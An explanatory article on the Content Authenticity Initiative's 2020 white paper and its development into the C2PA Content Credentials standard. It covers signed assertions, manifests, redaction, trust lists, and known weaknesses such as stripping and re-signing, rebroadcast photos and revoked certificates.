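# The Content Authenticity Initiative's 2020 White Paper "Setting the Standard for Digital Content Attribution"

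## What the white paper proposed and why

*The Content Authenticity Initiative: Setting the Standard for Digital Content Attribution* proposes a system for attaching a tamper-evident history to photographs, videos, sound recordings and documents. Anyone can still alter a tamper-evident history, but software that checks it can detect the change. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), an industry group that Adobe founded with The New York Times Company and Twitter, published the white paper on August 3, 2020. The paper outlines the system but leaves the exact file formats to later specifications, which a standards body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), went on to write. The result is now known publicly as Content Credentials.

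### Origin and authors

Adobe announced the CAI at its MAX conference on November 4, 2019. Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) is mostly a statement of intent. A technical team was still exploring the architecture, and Adobe invited other companies to join. Attaching attribution data was voluntary for creators and publishers from the start, according to Axios' *Adobe, Twitter, NYT launch effort to fight deepfakes* (2019).

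During 2020 Adobe showed partners an earlier version of the paper. In *Adobe Reinforces Commitment to Content Authenticity*, Allen listed four principles for it (privacy, interoperability, fit with existing workflows, and support for both cloud and file storage) and described the metadata as "immutable". By August the paper had nine principles and a weaker claim about the metadata. Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues concede in *The Content Authenticity Initiative* that a malicious user can strip the data from a file and re-sign it.

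The August version has eleven authors. Leonard Rosenthol, Andy Parsons and Eric Scouten worked at Adobe. The others were Jatin Aythora of the BBC, Bruce MacCormack of CBC/Radio-Canada, Paul England of Microsoft, Marc Lavallee of The New York Times Company, Jonathan Dotan of the Stanford Center for Blockchain Research, Sherif Hanna of the photo-verification company Truepic, Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human-rights organization that works with video. Eleven more people contributed, including one from Twitter, which was a founder of the initiative but had no author on the paper. Some of the authors continued to work on the subject for years. England, for example, is also an author of a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), which evaluates signed provenance alongside watermarks and fingerprints.

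### The argument for attribution

The argument starts from metadata, the information stored in a file about its origin, such as the photographer's name, the camera model and the time of capture. Anyone with ordinary software can rewrite it. Parsons, in *CAI Achieves Milestone*, calls such data "corruptible" and adds that most files appear online without it intact, so fact-checkers have to reconstruct a picture's origin by imperfect means. Creators therefore have no secure, standard way to vouch for a picture.

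Rosenthol and colleagues see three possible responses to misleading content: detection, education and attribution. They foresee an "escalating arms race" in detection, with forgers improving faster than the software and human reviewers that try to identify deceptive material. Education, through media-literacy campaigns and formal schooling, can teach people when to trust what they see, but it works slowly. Attribution is their term for letting creators and editors disclose who made or changed a file, what they changed and how. Unlike detection, which reacts to a file that already looks suspect, attribution supplies information beforehand.

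In a conference talk later that year, *An Introduction to the Content Authenticity Initiative*, Parsons (2020) reported that entrants in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest for detection software, had reached 65 percent accuracy. This figure gives the arms-race forecast some support because it is evidence that detectors were weak in 2020, but it falls well short of proving that they must always lose. The case for attribution depends only on the claim that viewers can't rely on detectors alone.

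It is harder to explain why the weakness of detection means that attribution will help. In the same talk, Parsons gave the example of a May 2019 video that made the US politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk. Whoever made it had no reason to attach a truthful history, and a voluntary system doesn't require them to.

One answer is that the system is for honest people and doesn't need liars to take part. Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, told CNN that the tool is for someone with "something that you want people to believe is true", as quoted in ETCentric's *Adobe Beta-Testing New Tool to Detect Manipulated Images*. According to Fortune (2020), Rao worried that once fakes become common, people "will not believe the lies nor the truth". Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* makes the point that dismissing a true report is very easy today. A newspaper with a signed original can answer a charge of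 fakery even if no forger ever signs anything. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a use of this kind in October 2026, the British government's trial of Content Credentials on its own material.

If nearly all honest files carried a signed history, its absence would be a warning. Tobin (2020), in *Are Your Images Safe Online?*, wrote that the hope behind the system was that people would be more skeptical of any photo without CAI data. How well this inference works depends almost entirely on adoption. Suppose that one file in ten is deceptive and that deceivers never sign. If 10 percent of honest files carry signed histories, an unsigned file has an 11 percent chance of being deceptive, barely above the original 10 percent. If 95 percent of honest files carry them, the chance rises to 69 percent.

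Even then, nearly a third of the unsigned files would be honest, perhaps from people with old phones or good reasons to stay hidden. World Privacy Forum raised the same problem about C2PA in 2025, noting that missing metadata alone can lower trust in a file. The calculation also overstates how well the system works, because deceivers can sign files too. The modest answer doesn't depend on any of these assumptions, but the ambitious one needs near-universal adoption and makes some honest people bear the consequences of lying.

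### Provenance and truth

"Setting the Standard for Digital Content Attribution" defines provenance as any information that a file's producers and custodians wish to disclose, in a verifiable manner, about its creation and what anyone has done to it since. Disclosure is voluntary, so a photographer may record the camera but leave out the place, and what remains is still provenance.

The verification relies on standard cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a short string that software computes from a file's data. Changing even one pixel changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from data with a private key and that others check with the matching public key. FADGI, a US federal group concerned with digitization standards, uses the standards agency NIST's definition of a signature. Under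 that definition, a signature lets others verify where data came from and that it has not changed, and makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed it. A certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to a named holder. C2PA uses certificates in the X.509 format, which also secures websites and signed PDFs (C2PA, 2025).

A photographer could pay two men to stage a street fight and photograph them with a camera that signs its pictures. The record would correctly identify the camera, time and street, and it would list no edits because there were none. The hash would match and the signature would be valid. If a website then ran the picture as news of a riot, readers would be misled even though every signed statement was true and nobody had tampered with anything.

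"Setting the Standard for Digital Content Attribution" says that CAI specifications "should not provide value judgments" about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". Software checks only that the data belongs to the file, is correctly formed and is free from tampering. The paper warns that valid CAI data implies nothing about whether the content is trustworthy. The check also does not establish that each signed statement is correct. For example, a camera whose clock is a day behind will sign the wrong date, and the signature will still pass.

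Rosenthol and colleagues give little argument for this neutrality, but a likely reason is that an illustrator's composite and a doctored news photograph may contain the same edit. A standard that graded histories would have to decide which edits deceive, for every genre and every country. The white paper instead proposes showing the edit and letting the viewer judge. Axios' *Adobe's effort to catch deep fakes hits key milestone* (2022) pointed out a drawback when the C2PA specification came out: a picture can go through the whole process and still be heavily altered, so the public has to learn what "authenticated" means.

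Some of the CAI's own language made that lesson harder. In its mission statement, the CAI promised to supplement subjective judgments with "objective facts", and Parsons told the 2020 conference that assertions, the individual entries in a file's record, "represent distinct facts". The white paper more accurately calls them "distinct pieces of information". C2PA later chose "statements" and "trust signals" for the introduction to version 1.0 of its specification. The photograph of the staged fight is authentic under that specification's glossary, which defines authenticity in a narrow technical sense, as a set of facts (the provenance data and the hashes that bind it to the file) that anyone can verify have not been tampered with.

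### The nine principles

The authors then set nine requirements for any later specification. WITNESS, in *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020), cites most of them by section number, from privacy at 2.2 to misuse at 2.9. A later copy of the text in StratML, a format for strategic plans, renumbers them as Goals 1 to 9 and has its own dates rather than the paper's. Each requirement in that copy is a sentence or two long. C2PA's Guiding Principles repeat those sentences almost word for word and add further rules under most of them.

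| Principle | Force | Wording of 2020, in brief | Examples of detail in C2PA's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable disclosure | should | Producers and custodians can state verifiably what they wish to disclose; no verdict on the data | None; "assertions included within" replaces "data" |
| Privacy | must | Respect the common privacy concerns of creators, publishers and consumers | Naming a person or organization stays optional; tools must obtain informed consent |
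| Global users | must | Consider the needs of users throughout the world | The system must be able to run on cheaper and older phones |
| Interoperability | should | Different tools work together to create, maintain and display provenance | Any compliant tool must be able to read another's files |
| Existing workflows | must | Fit in through small additions to existing tools | Support all common file formats; detect and document gaps left by non-compliant tools |
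| Performance | should | Avoid unreasonable performance characteristics | Consider cameras, connected devices and low-cost phones |
| Simplicity and cost | should | Avoid unreasonable complexity and cost for implementers | No duty to provide cloud hosting |
| Extensibility | should | Leave room for authenticity data to grow and change | Backward-compatible changes; vendors may add their own data |
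| Review for misuse | must | Review for abuse, threats to human rights and disproportionate risks to vulnerable groups | Security experts must review before public implementation |

In standards documents, "must" marks an absolute requirement, while "should" allows exceptions for good reason. C2PA kept the 2020 white paper's choice of "must" or "should" in all nine cases, so the four absolute requirements still concern privacy, global users, workflows and misuse.

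A "must" is binding only to the extent that its meaning is clear, so the details C2PA added are important. For example, a camera maker that wrote each owner's legal name into every photograph could dispute which privacy concerns are "common" under the 2020 wording. It could not defend the practice under C2PA's rules, which require tools to let users control what identity, if any, goes into the data. C2PA also made the paper's advice on consent stricter. The paper recommended that users make intentional decisions about what a tool records, whereas C2PA requires tools to disclose what they will capture and obtain informed consent first.

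Like the paper, C2PA's principles let creators and publishers remove sensitive information before sharing a file, but they also require a way to mark some information as not removable. Compliant tools must refuse to validate a file if someone has removed marked information. This protects an edit history from a dishonest publisher, but it could also prevent an activist from removing a marked location without making the file fail validation. The principles don't specify which kinds of information should be marked.

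The introduction to specification 1.0 also follows the paper's opening nearly line by line, including the phrase "extraordinary challenges to trust in media". C2PA writes "provenance" where the paper has "attribution", and drops both the comparison with detection and education and a passage about people who make synthetic content with AI. Its short list of design goals is almost all about engineering. By version 1.1, in September 2022, C2PA had a list of fourteen, with privacy at the top and an entry for harms and misuse. In both the paper and 1.0, consumers were to have awareness of "who has altered content". The later introduction in C2PA's *Content Credentials* has only "awareness of altered content" and treats the source of a change as something the record could include, which better fits a system in which nobody has to give a name.

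### From the CAI to C2PA

C2PA grew out of the CAI and Project Origin, which the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Microsoft and The New York Times founded in 2019 to combat disinformation in digital news, according to C2PA. The two groups overlapped. Aythora, England, Lavallee and MacCormack also co-wrote *Multi-stakeholder media provenance management to counter synthetic media risks in news publishing* (Aythora, Burke‐Agüero and colleagues, 2020). C2PA began work in February 2021 as the common standards body, and by May Rosenthol was chairing its technical working group, according to the title page of *Content Authenticity and PDF* (Rosenthol, 2021). The CAI continued as a membership community that promotes the standard and offers open-source tools. C2PA released a draft specification on September 1, 2021. Version 1.0 is variously dated to December 2021, when it was first released according to the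 specification's version history, and January 26, 2022, when it was publicly announced. Version 2.3 is dated January 5, 2026 (C2PA, 2026), and version 2.4 was current in July, when C2PA issued its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). Version 2.5 is dated October 2026.

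## How a file would carry its signed history

In the white paper's design, each camera, program or publisher that handles a file can add a signed record of what it did, and these records together form the file's history. Rosenthol and colleagues call anyone or anything that adds to the history an "actor", such as a person who types in a copyright notice or a camera that records its model and the time on its clock.

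### Assertions and claims

An assertion is one statement by an actor about an asset, the paper's word for a photo, video or other file. The CAI expected most assertions to be in JSON, a text format that lists names and values. Some assertion types would come from the CAI's specification and others from existing metadata standards, and companies could define their own. In October 2020, Parsons listed several planned types, including thumbnails, copyright, edit actions, and separate types for broad and precise location.

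To turn assertions into a claim, software hashes each one and collects the hashes in a new data structure. It adds a hash of the asset's own data, such as the pixels of a photo, and signs the result. With H as the hash function, a₁ to aₙ as the assertions and D as the asset's data, the claim and its signature are roughly:

C = (H(a₁), …, H(aₙ), H(D), reference to the previous claim)

S = Sign(private key, C)

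The signature covers only the claim, C, but this protects everything whose hash is in C. Changing one letter of an assertion a₁ changes its hash, H(a₁), which then no longer matches the value in C. An actor makes a new claim at each key point in the asset's history, such as capture, the end of an edit or posting online. Each claim refers to the one before it, so the claims form a chain.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021) called the white paper "foundational", and C2PA kept both assertions and claims. It added the manifest, a package that holds one claim, its signature and its assertions. C2PA now also calls a manifest a "Content Credential". Version 1.0 of the specification puts all of a file's manifests in a manifest store. The last one, the active manifest, describes the file's current state.

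C2PA made two smaller changes in the same version. It made the hash of the asset's data an assertion, which every manifest that records new or changed content must include. It also moved typical assertions from JSON to CBOR, a compact binary format for the same sort of names and values, although it still allows JSON. A likely reason is that two JSON texts with the same content but different spacing have different hashes, and one of the CAI's design goals in 2020 was that assertions should hash consistently.

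### Ingredients

A poster might combine a photograph, a stock picture of a boat and some lettering. A single chain of claims can't describe its history, because the photograph and the stock picture each have their own. The white paper's solution is an ingredient assertion, which points to the claims and assertions of an existing asset used in the new one. The idea comes from the "pantry and ingredient" model for composed documents in XMP, an established standard for storing metadata in files. If the stock picture has no signed history, the poster's claim can still name it as an ingredient, but that branch of the history ends there.

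C2PA kept ingredients and also uses them in place of a field for the previous claim. For example, a cropped photo lists the original photo as an ingredient with the relationship "parentOf". A manifest can have at most one such parent. Software must also copy the ingredient's manifests into the new file. A poster that used a photo with three manifests would therefore contain those three, its own, and any that came with the boat.

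### A photograph with three claims

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, an editor crops it, and a newspaper publishes it, all using tools that support the system.

| Stage | Who signs | Assertions | Data behind the asset hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera | Model, time, broad location, precise location, thumbnail | The full picture |
| Crop | The editing program | Crop, new thumbnail | The cropped picture |
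| Publication | The newspaper's publishing system | Caption, copyright | The published file |

A reader's software can check all three signatures, compare every assertion with its hash, and compare the published file with the hash that the newspaper signed. It can't compare the published file with the hash in the camera's claim, because the camera hashed the full picture and the reader has only the crop.

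C2PA acknowledges this limit in version 1.0. Ingredients may not be available when someone checks the final file, so software can't always check their hashes. The program that adds an ingredient can record whether it passed its checks at that time. The reader therefore relies on the editing program for the connection between the camera's picture and the crop. A dishonest program with an accepted certificate could attach the camera's claim to another picture and call it a crop. The signatures alone wouldn't reveal the swap, though an attentive reader might notice it because the camera's signed thumbnail would still show the flooded street.

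If someone opens the published picture in an ordinary program, alters one pixel and saves it with the signed data intact, the signatures and assertions still pass, but the file no longer matches the hash in the newspaper's manifest. The software can report that the file changed after the newspaper signed it, but not which pixel changed, who changed it or whether the change matters. A messaging app that compresses the picture would cause the same failure, so "Setting the Standard for Digital Content Attribution" calls for social platforms to record compression and cropping in CAI data of their own.

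Suppose someone edits an assertion in the camera's record, changing the time from two o'clock to four. The assertion no longer matches its hash in the camera's claim. The forger can replace that hash too, but the signature covers the claim, so the signature fails. To make a new signature that passes as the camera's, the forger would need the camera's private key. Under version 1.0, the software must reject the claim if either the hash doesn't match or the signature fails.

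These checks can reveal tampering but not prevent it, and they work only while the record stays with the file. If the forger strips all three claims and signs a new one, the new claim's hashes will match the altered picture, so the file will pass the checks if the reader's software accepts the signer.

### Redaction

Suppose instead that the precise location would reveal the photographer's home. The newspaper can redact it by removing that assertion and recording the removal in its own claim. The record includes the type of information removed but not the information itself. Rosenthol and colleagues' other two examples are the identity of someone who captured a video and an old thumbnail that shows something since cropped out. The thumbnail example applies to the flood picture too, since the camera's thumbnail still shows whatever the editor cut away.

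The camera's claim doesn't change, so its signature still passes. The claim still contains a reference to the precise location assertion and that assertion's hash. When the reader's software can't find the assertion, it looks in the later claim for a record of its removal. It can then report that the newspaper removed a precise location, while the camera model, time and broad location remain available to check. If the newspaper had deleted the location without recording the deletion, software following version 1.0 would reject the claim because data listed in it would be missing.

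A newspaper can redact one of the camera's assertions but can't modify it, even if the change is recorded. If it could replace the street name, the new text would appear among the camera's statements, whereas removing an assertion attributes nothing new to the camera. If the location is wrong, the newspaper can redact it and add the correct one in an assertion under its own signature.

If a removed assertion was predictable, the hash that stays behind can be used to recover it. For example, a city 20 kilometers across contains between 100 and 200 million positions at a precision of a thousandth of a minute of latitude and longitude. An ordinary computer could hash all of them within minutes and find the one that matches. This works only if the rest of the assertion is known or easy to guess, and including random data in the assertion would prevent it.

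Redaction also doesn't affect anything outside the signed record. Cameras usually write details into ordinary Exif metadata as well, and a location stored there remains unless someone deletes it separately. In version 1.0, the asset hash normally covers Exif data, so deleting the location requires a new hash. Blurring a face is technically an edit because it changes the pixels, although WITNESS described it as a form of redaction, as does the white paper in one of its workflows.

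C2PA kept redaction and added stricter rules. In version 1.0, an actor can redact assertions only from an ingredient's manifest, never from the claim it is making. Software either deletes the assertion or overwrites its contents with zeros, and lists it in the "redacted_assertions" field. If the picture stays the same, the software records the redaction in an update manifest, which has no new asset hash.

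The most important new rule prohibits redacting "c2pa.actions", the record of edits. The white paper had no such exception and let people and software decide which removals were acceptable. Under the paper's scheme, the newspaper could have removed the crop assertion and left only a note that an edit record was missing. Software following version 1.0 must reject a claim if someone has done this. The design goals of version 1.0 also allow redaction only "provided that the author permits it", but the steps for checking a redacted assertion include no test for permission.

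Recent versions follow the same pattern. Under C2PA's guidance for version 2.2, software adds a new manifest for changes and records any removals there as redactions, and version 2.3 still has a section on redaction. Adobe's open-source library *c2pa 0.83.0* (2026) includes an example program that removes GPS coordinates from a signed picture. The program adds an update manifest with a "c2pa.redacted" action, gives personal information as the reason, and confirms that the file still passes validation. Version 1.0 of the specification didn't allow update manifests to contain actions, so C2PA must have relaxed that rule.

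The same example shows a drawback of removing whole assertions. The coordinates share one assertion with the camera's make and model, so removing it deletes all three. The CAI's 2020 list had separate types for broad and precise location, which would have let a publisher remove the street and keep the city.

C2PA became more cautious in describing who decides what goes into the record. The introduction to version 1.0 states that creators and publishers always control which data is included. In a later introduction, C2PA only "strongly encouraged" implementers to give creators that control.

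### Storage and retrieval

The white paper allows assertions and claims to be stored in the file, in the cloud or partly in both, because some users want to avoid cloud services. Data stored in the file travels with it and can be read offline, but any program that rewrites the file can drop it. Data in the cloud isn't lost when a program rewrites the file, but the reader's software must be able to find it and the host must keep it available.

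Version 1.0 of the C2PA specification still allows a manifest to be embedded in the file or stored separately, and it sets out where an embedded manifest goes in each common format. For example, a JPEG stores it in segments of at most 64 kilobytes, and a PDF carries it as an embedded file. Plain text, GIF and BMP files need a separate manifest. C2PA also suggests a separate one where the manifest would be larger than the content, or where nobody should alter the original file. Large assertions can be stored online, with a link and a hash in the manifest, but software doesn't have to download them to validate the rest.

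A file with an embedded manifest has to contain a hash of itself, but inserting the hash changes the file. C2PA solves this by reserving space for the manifest, leaving that space out of the calculation and filling it in afterwards. The signature still protects the manifest because it covers the claim, which contains hashes of its assertions. Software can hash a long video in separate pieces, so a player can check each piece without downloading the whole file.

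The white paper relied on XMP to help software find the claim because many existing tools can read XMP. XMP has a smaller role in version 1.0. Software first looks for a manifest in the standard place for the file's format. If it finds none, it tries a link sent by the web server, an address in the XMP data, or a file with the same name and the ending ".c2pa". Version 1.0 still recommends an XMP pointer to the active manifest, even for a manifest inside the file. The heading of the corresponding section in version 2.3 refers to an "external Manifest", which suggests that the pointer is now only for manifests stored outside the file.

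### Signature formats and timestamps

The white paper based its signatures on Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), a standard way to package a signature on any kind of data. It recommended a stricter form, CAdES, to comply with eIDAS, the European Union's law on electronic signatures. By October 2020, the CAI's list of core technologies included CMS, CAdES and JUMBF, a container format from the JPEG family that stores data in labeled boxes.

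C2PA kept JUMBF as the container for manifests but replaced CMS and CAdES with COSE, a signature format designed for CBOR data. Version 1.0 requires COSE for every signature in a manifest. This changed how signatures are packaged more than the underlying cryptography, which still uses standard algorithms such as RSA and ECDSA. C2PA also adapted its structures for timestamps and revoked certificates from JAdES, a European signature format for JSON related to CAdES.

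The white paper also recommends a trusted timestamp. The signer sends a hash to an independent timestamp authority, which signs it together with the current time. This proves the signature existed by then and can help show which of two competing histories came first.

Timestamps are still optional in version 1.0, but a manifest without one stops being valid when its signer's certificate expires. If the camera's certificate expired in March, an untouched picture from January would fail in April, because the software couldn't tell whether the camera had signed it while the certificate was valid. The introduction to version 1.0 states that manifests remain valid indefinitely, but under the detailed rules this is true only of those with timestamps. A camera without an internet connection can't get a timestamp when it takes the picture. Version 2.3 includes timestamps among its standard assertions,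 which may offer a way to add one later.

### How much new technology?

Rosenthol and colleagues wanted to create "only the minimum required novel technology", and C2PA repeated this goal in version 1.0 of its specification. But the main text of version 2.3 runs to page 246. Validation takes up about 46 pages, and live video has its own chapter.

In a 2025 paper, C2PA defended its choice of existing standards, such as X.509, CBOR and JUMBF, over new ones. It noted that X.509 certificates have supported trust in digital communications for decades. C2PA makes a similar case for JUMBF in version 1.0, arguing that using CBOR for the whole manifest would have meant reinventing features that JUMBF already had, and that software would often have needed to read JUMBF-style boxes anyway.

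The defense is convincing for the cryptography, where a homemade design would be most dangerous. C2PA invented no hash function, signature algorithm or certificate format. Its new work is the rules that connect existing parts, such as how a manifest refers to an ingredient, when a missing assertion is acceptable and where the data goes in each kind of file. These rules account for much of the length.

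The argument for using existing standards is less convincing on cost, which the white paper treated as a separate principle. A company that writes its own validator has to handle JUMBF, CBOR, COSE, certificates, timestamps and the storage rules for every format it supports. The fact that most of those standards already existed doesn't reduce this work. Free software can spare many companies from doing it. With Adobe's library, a short program can sign a picture, redact its location and check the result.

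## Whose signature counts and which attacks remain

Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a photograph with it, so a valid signature is useful only if the reader has reason to trust the signer. Rosenthol and colleagues therefore planned a Trust List of accepted certificates, or of the authorities that issue them. Software would treat a file as properly attributed only if the list covered its signer. Web browsers and PDF readers already used such lists, as did the European Union for electronic signatures.

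### Signing on behalf of users

In the 2020 design, the certificate usually belongs to the maker of the camera or software, or to an organization such as the BBC, rather than to the photographer. The certificate holder signs "on behalf of" whoever did the work. If a freelancer crops a picture in Photoshop, the signature shows that Adobe's program recorded the crop. A freelancer who wants credit can add an identity assertion if the certificate holder can reliably establish who the freelancer is.

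*Setting the Standard for Digital Content Attribution* recommends this arrangement because private keys are hard for ordinary people to manage. Someone who loses a key can no longer sign with it, and someone whose key leaks can be impersonated. The arrangement also lets people stay anonymous or use a pseudonym. In addition, an organization's certificate can be tied to a web domain, so software can detect when a claim signed by a newspaper contains a link to some other site.

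Camera certificates involve a trade-off between anonymity and security. If every camera has its own certificate, anyone can see that two anonymous pictures came from the same camera. If all cameras of one model share a certificate, that link disappears, but a single misuse may force the maker to revoke the certificate for every honest owner. The white paper mentions one-time keys, which are discarded after one signature. They would ease both problems, but each device would need a steady supply of them.

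Other projects had looked at distributed ledgers, such as blockchains, in which many computers keep matching copies of a record. Rosenthol and colleagues left ledgers optional. They thought one compulsory ledger for all content might not scale and might be "at odds with the spirit of decentralization". The second reason is odd because the paper itself proposes a single Trust List. A better reason is that the list would still be needed, since a ledger can't show whether a signer deserves trust. It can show that a claim existed by a certain date and that no host has changed it since.

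### From an open question to an official list

The paper left governance of the Trust List out of scope. WITNESS, which had helped to write the paper, called the matter "as yet undefined" and asked that the list include global, open-source and non-commercial projects. WITNESS also wanted independent audits of compliant tools, which the paper didn't provide for.

For a time, people could sign media with certificates they had issued to themselves, and software accepted these as trusted, according to *Content Credentials*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain published in January 2025. C2PA has since corrected this. Accepting such certificates departed from the 2020 design, which had called for a list of approved signers from the start.

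C2PA (2025) dates its official Trust List to version 2.0 of the specification, in January 2024, but adds that until recently the list was unofficial and maintained internally. The public route onto the list is the C2PA Conformance Program, which opened in June 2025 and covers tools that sign, tools that check, and certificate authorities. The maker of a signing tool makes a legal agreement with C2PA and submits evidence that the tool meets the program's requirements. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the application must describe how the product generates and stores its keys. A certificate authority then issues a certificate that records the product's security level. At first there were two levels, and applicants vouched for their own compliance because audits would have delayed the launch, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program*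 (2025).

Until then, C2PA had relied on an interim list. It accepted new certificates through December 31, 2025, and the public Verify site showed files signed with them as trusted, with a disclaimer about the older trust model. C2PA froze the list on January 1, 2026. One aim of the transition was to avoid disruption (Quinn, 2025), and certificates already on the list remain valid for legacy support. A camera on the old list can therefore still produce accepted signatures without going through the new program.

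As World Privacy Forum describes this trust model, certified authorities decide which signals count as fully trusted. This centralizes a good deal of control. It also involves a conflict of interest, because in January 2025 C2PA's steering committee included Adobe, Google, Sony and Truepic, whose own products create signed records and compete with others that need approval.

C2PA responds that provenance needs its own list because it is a different problem from securing websites, and that any certificate authority that meets the published requirements can join. Paquin notes that whoever checks a file is responsible for choosing which lists to trust, and that lists for particular fields are outside C2PA's scope. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, runs one for verified publishers, including Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. But most people will probably never change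 the list their software came with.

In its defense, C2PA does not discuss the burden of meeting its requirements. A volunteer who writes a free camera app for activists has to sign the agreement, supply the security documents and get the certificate before the app's pictures count as trusted. Without these, the app can still sign pictures, but software that follows the official list will report an untrusted source. WITNESS had asked for this kind of project to be included.

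### Threats the authors saw

The white paper has a section on security, trust and privacy considerations, but it isn't a formal threat model, which would specify what an attacker can do and which properties should hold anyway. C2PA later published *C2PA Security Considerations*, which catalogs threats and countermeasures but doesn't estimate how likely each threat is.

Rosenthol and colleagues defend against stolen certificates with the Trust List, whose managers can exclude or revoke a signer. They also advise companies to protect their keys with a cloud service, a hardware enclave (a sealed-off part of a chip) or one-time keys. They use the domain check to defend against misleading links. C2PA later had to deal with another problem with links, because fetching a record from a web address can alert the host that someone is viewing the file. Its specification recommends, but doesn't require,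 looking for a separate manifest file.

The white paper acknowledges two other attacks. In the first, a thief strips the signed record from a photograph and adds a new claim of authorship. The Trust List does little to prevent this because it screens toolmakers, not their customers, so a thief who uses approved software gets an approved signature. Software that works properly would at least record that it had opened an existing file. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) still lists this attack among C2PA's weaknesses.

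The second attack is to photograph a print or a screen, which the paper calls the "analog hole" or "rebroadcast attack". If a signing camera photographs a fake picture on a monitor, it will correctly record its own model, the time and the place, so the photograph will pass every check.

### Five partial remedies

The white paper suggests five techniques that others could add to the core system to counter these two attacks. It describes them as supports for human judgment, not as "technological guarantees".

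A watermark hidden in the pixels can identify a file's current claim, so software can recover the claim after someone strips it from the file. C2PA developed this idea into the "soft binding", in which software reads an identifier from the watermark, sends it to a repository of stored manifests and gets back the matching one. A file with this kind of backup has a "Durable Content Credential". C2PA doesn't run the repositories, and their operators set their own privacy policies. How software should find the right repository without a central directory is still under discussion.

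A recovered manifest is less useful than an attached one. Most upload paths strip credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and many platforms also resize or compress pictures. The watermark may survive this, but the picture's data will no longer match the hash in the recovered manifest. Software can then report that the picture derives from a signed one, but it can't rule out that someone has altered the scene.

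In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) examined 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. They had high confidence in 20, all of which involved either a valid attached manifest or a watermark that led to a stored manifest with a matching hash. They recommend that public tools consider showing only these results.

Their proposed order of checks also leaves a gap, because software that finds a valid manifest doesn't go on to look for a watermark. A thief who strips the manifest from a photograph and signs the picture again would pass the first check, even if a watermark in the picture pointed to the photographer's original record. Always checking for both would expose the contradiction, unless the thief had also removed the watermark, which Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to do.

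A camera with suitable hardware can record a depth map, which gives the distance to different points in the scene. This directly addresses the rebroadcast attack, because a photographed screen is flat, unlike a street. Version 1.0 of the C2PA specification included an assertion for depth maps, and Sony has built a 3D check into its authenticity system for news organizations. A flat result doesn't prove a rebroadcast, however, since a genuine photograph of a painting is flat too.

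A similarity search looks for near-identical pictures and can show that a supposedly new photograph appeared online years ago. C2PA's version computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from a picture's general appearance and uses it to look up stored manifests when a file has neither a manifest nor a watermark. Different pictures can have matching fingerprints, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results. *Authenticated Contradictions* adds that attackers can exploit these false matches to give their content the recorded history of someone else's. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints unsuitable for high-confidence results but useful to forensic investigators.

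**Trusted timestamps.** Rosenthol and colleagues argue that when identical files have different histories, the earlier claims are likely to be the trustworthy ones. This works if the photographer signs first, but a thief can sign first instead. For example, a photographer might post an unsigned picture from an old phone on Monday, and a thief might download it, sign it and obtain a trusted timestamp on Tuesday. If the photographer discovers the theft on Friday and signs the original then, the thief's claim is three days older.

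The thief's timestamp accurately proves that the thief's signature existed on Tuesday, but it doesn't show who took the picture. In 2020 almost every photographer was vulnerable to this, because hardly anyone had a signing tool. The argument therefore protects people who already use the system and can give a thief new evidence against everyone else. The photographer's best defense is Monday's post, which a similarity search might find.

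Software can catch a signer using another company's name by comparing the organizations named in a record with the domain of the signing certificate. In the paper's example, this would stop a signer at "badsoftware.com" from claiming that someone had edited a picture in Adobe Photoshop. The comparison does not detect false claims that a signer makes under its own name.

### The 2026 security analysis

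In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they call the first comprehensive, independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the NSA. They studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators (programs that check signed files) and version 0.1 of the conformance program. They also modeled the core protocols mathematically and analyzed them with CPSA, software that explores the ways a protocol can run when an attacker interferes.

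The researchers tested C2PA against five goals and concluded that it met none of them. Two came from C2PA itself, which aims to detect changes to the signed record and to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers added three that they consider essential: the signing tool and the validator should agree on the timestamp, validators should agree with each other, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable.

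Ordinary tampering can still be detected. Editing a signed caption, for example, breaks its hash, and Golaszewski and colleagues describe the underlying cryptography as "battle tested". C2PA fails its own two goals mainly because validators may accept a certificate after its owner has revoked it. The other three goals are reasonable, but C2PA had not promised to meet them.

Most of the faults arose after 2020. The white paper listed managing revoked certificates as one purpose of the Trust List, but C2PA made checking for them optional. It did so to protect privacy, because the method it permits is to ask an online service about a particular certificate. C2PA forbids downloadable lists of all revoked certificates, although the researchers consider them much better for privacy.

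Adam Horshack demonstrated that the Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon then revoked its certificate. The researchers date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, one validator in the conformance program still reported the image's signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. A forgery involving Android followed in August 2026.

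The Content Authenticity Initiative argues that software doesn't need to check online for revocation each time someone opens a file, because a trusted timestamp can show that the signature was made while the certificate was still valid. This protects honest pictures signed before a key was stolen, but it also protects forgeries made with the stolen key before the maker discovered the theft, since their timestamps also predate the revocation.

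An attacker can replace a timestamp without detection because nothing in the signed data refers to it. It is less clear whether the 2020 design had this flaw. Rosenthol and colleagues wanted a timestamp to prove when a signature existed. Such a timestamp has to be made after the signature, so the signature can't cover it. But the CAdES field they named is for a timestamp made before signing, which the signature would cover. Golaszewski and colleagues now recommend signed assertions that contain timestamps.

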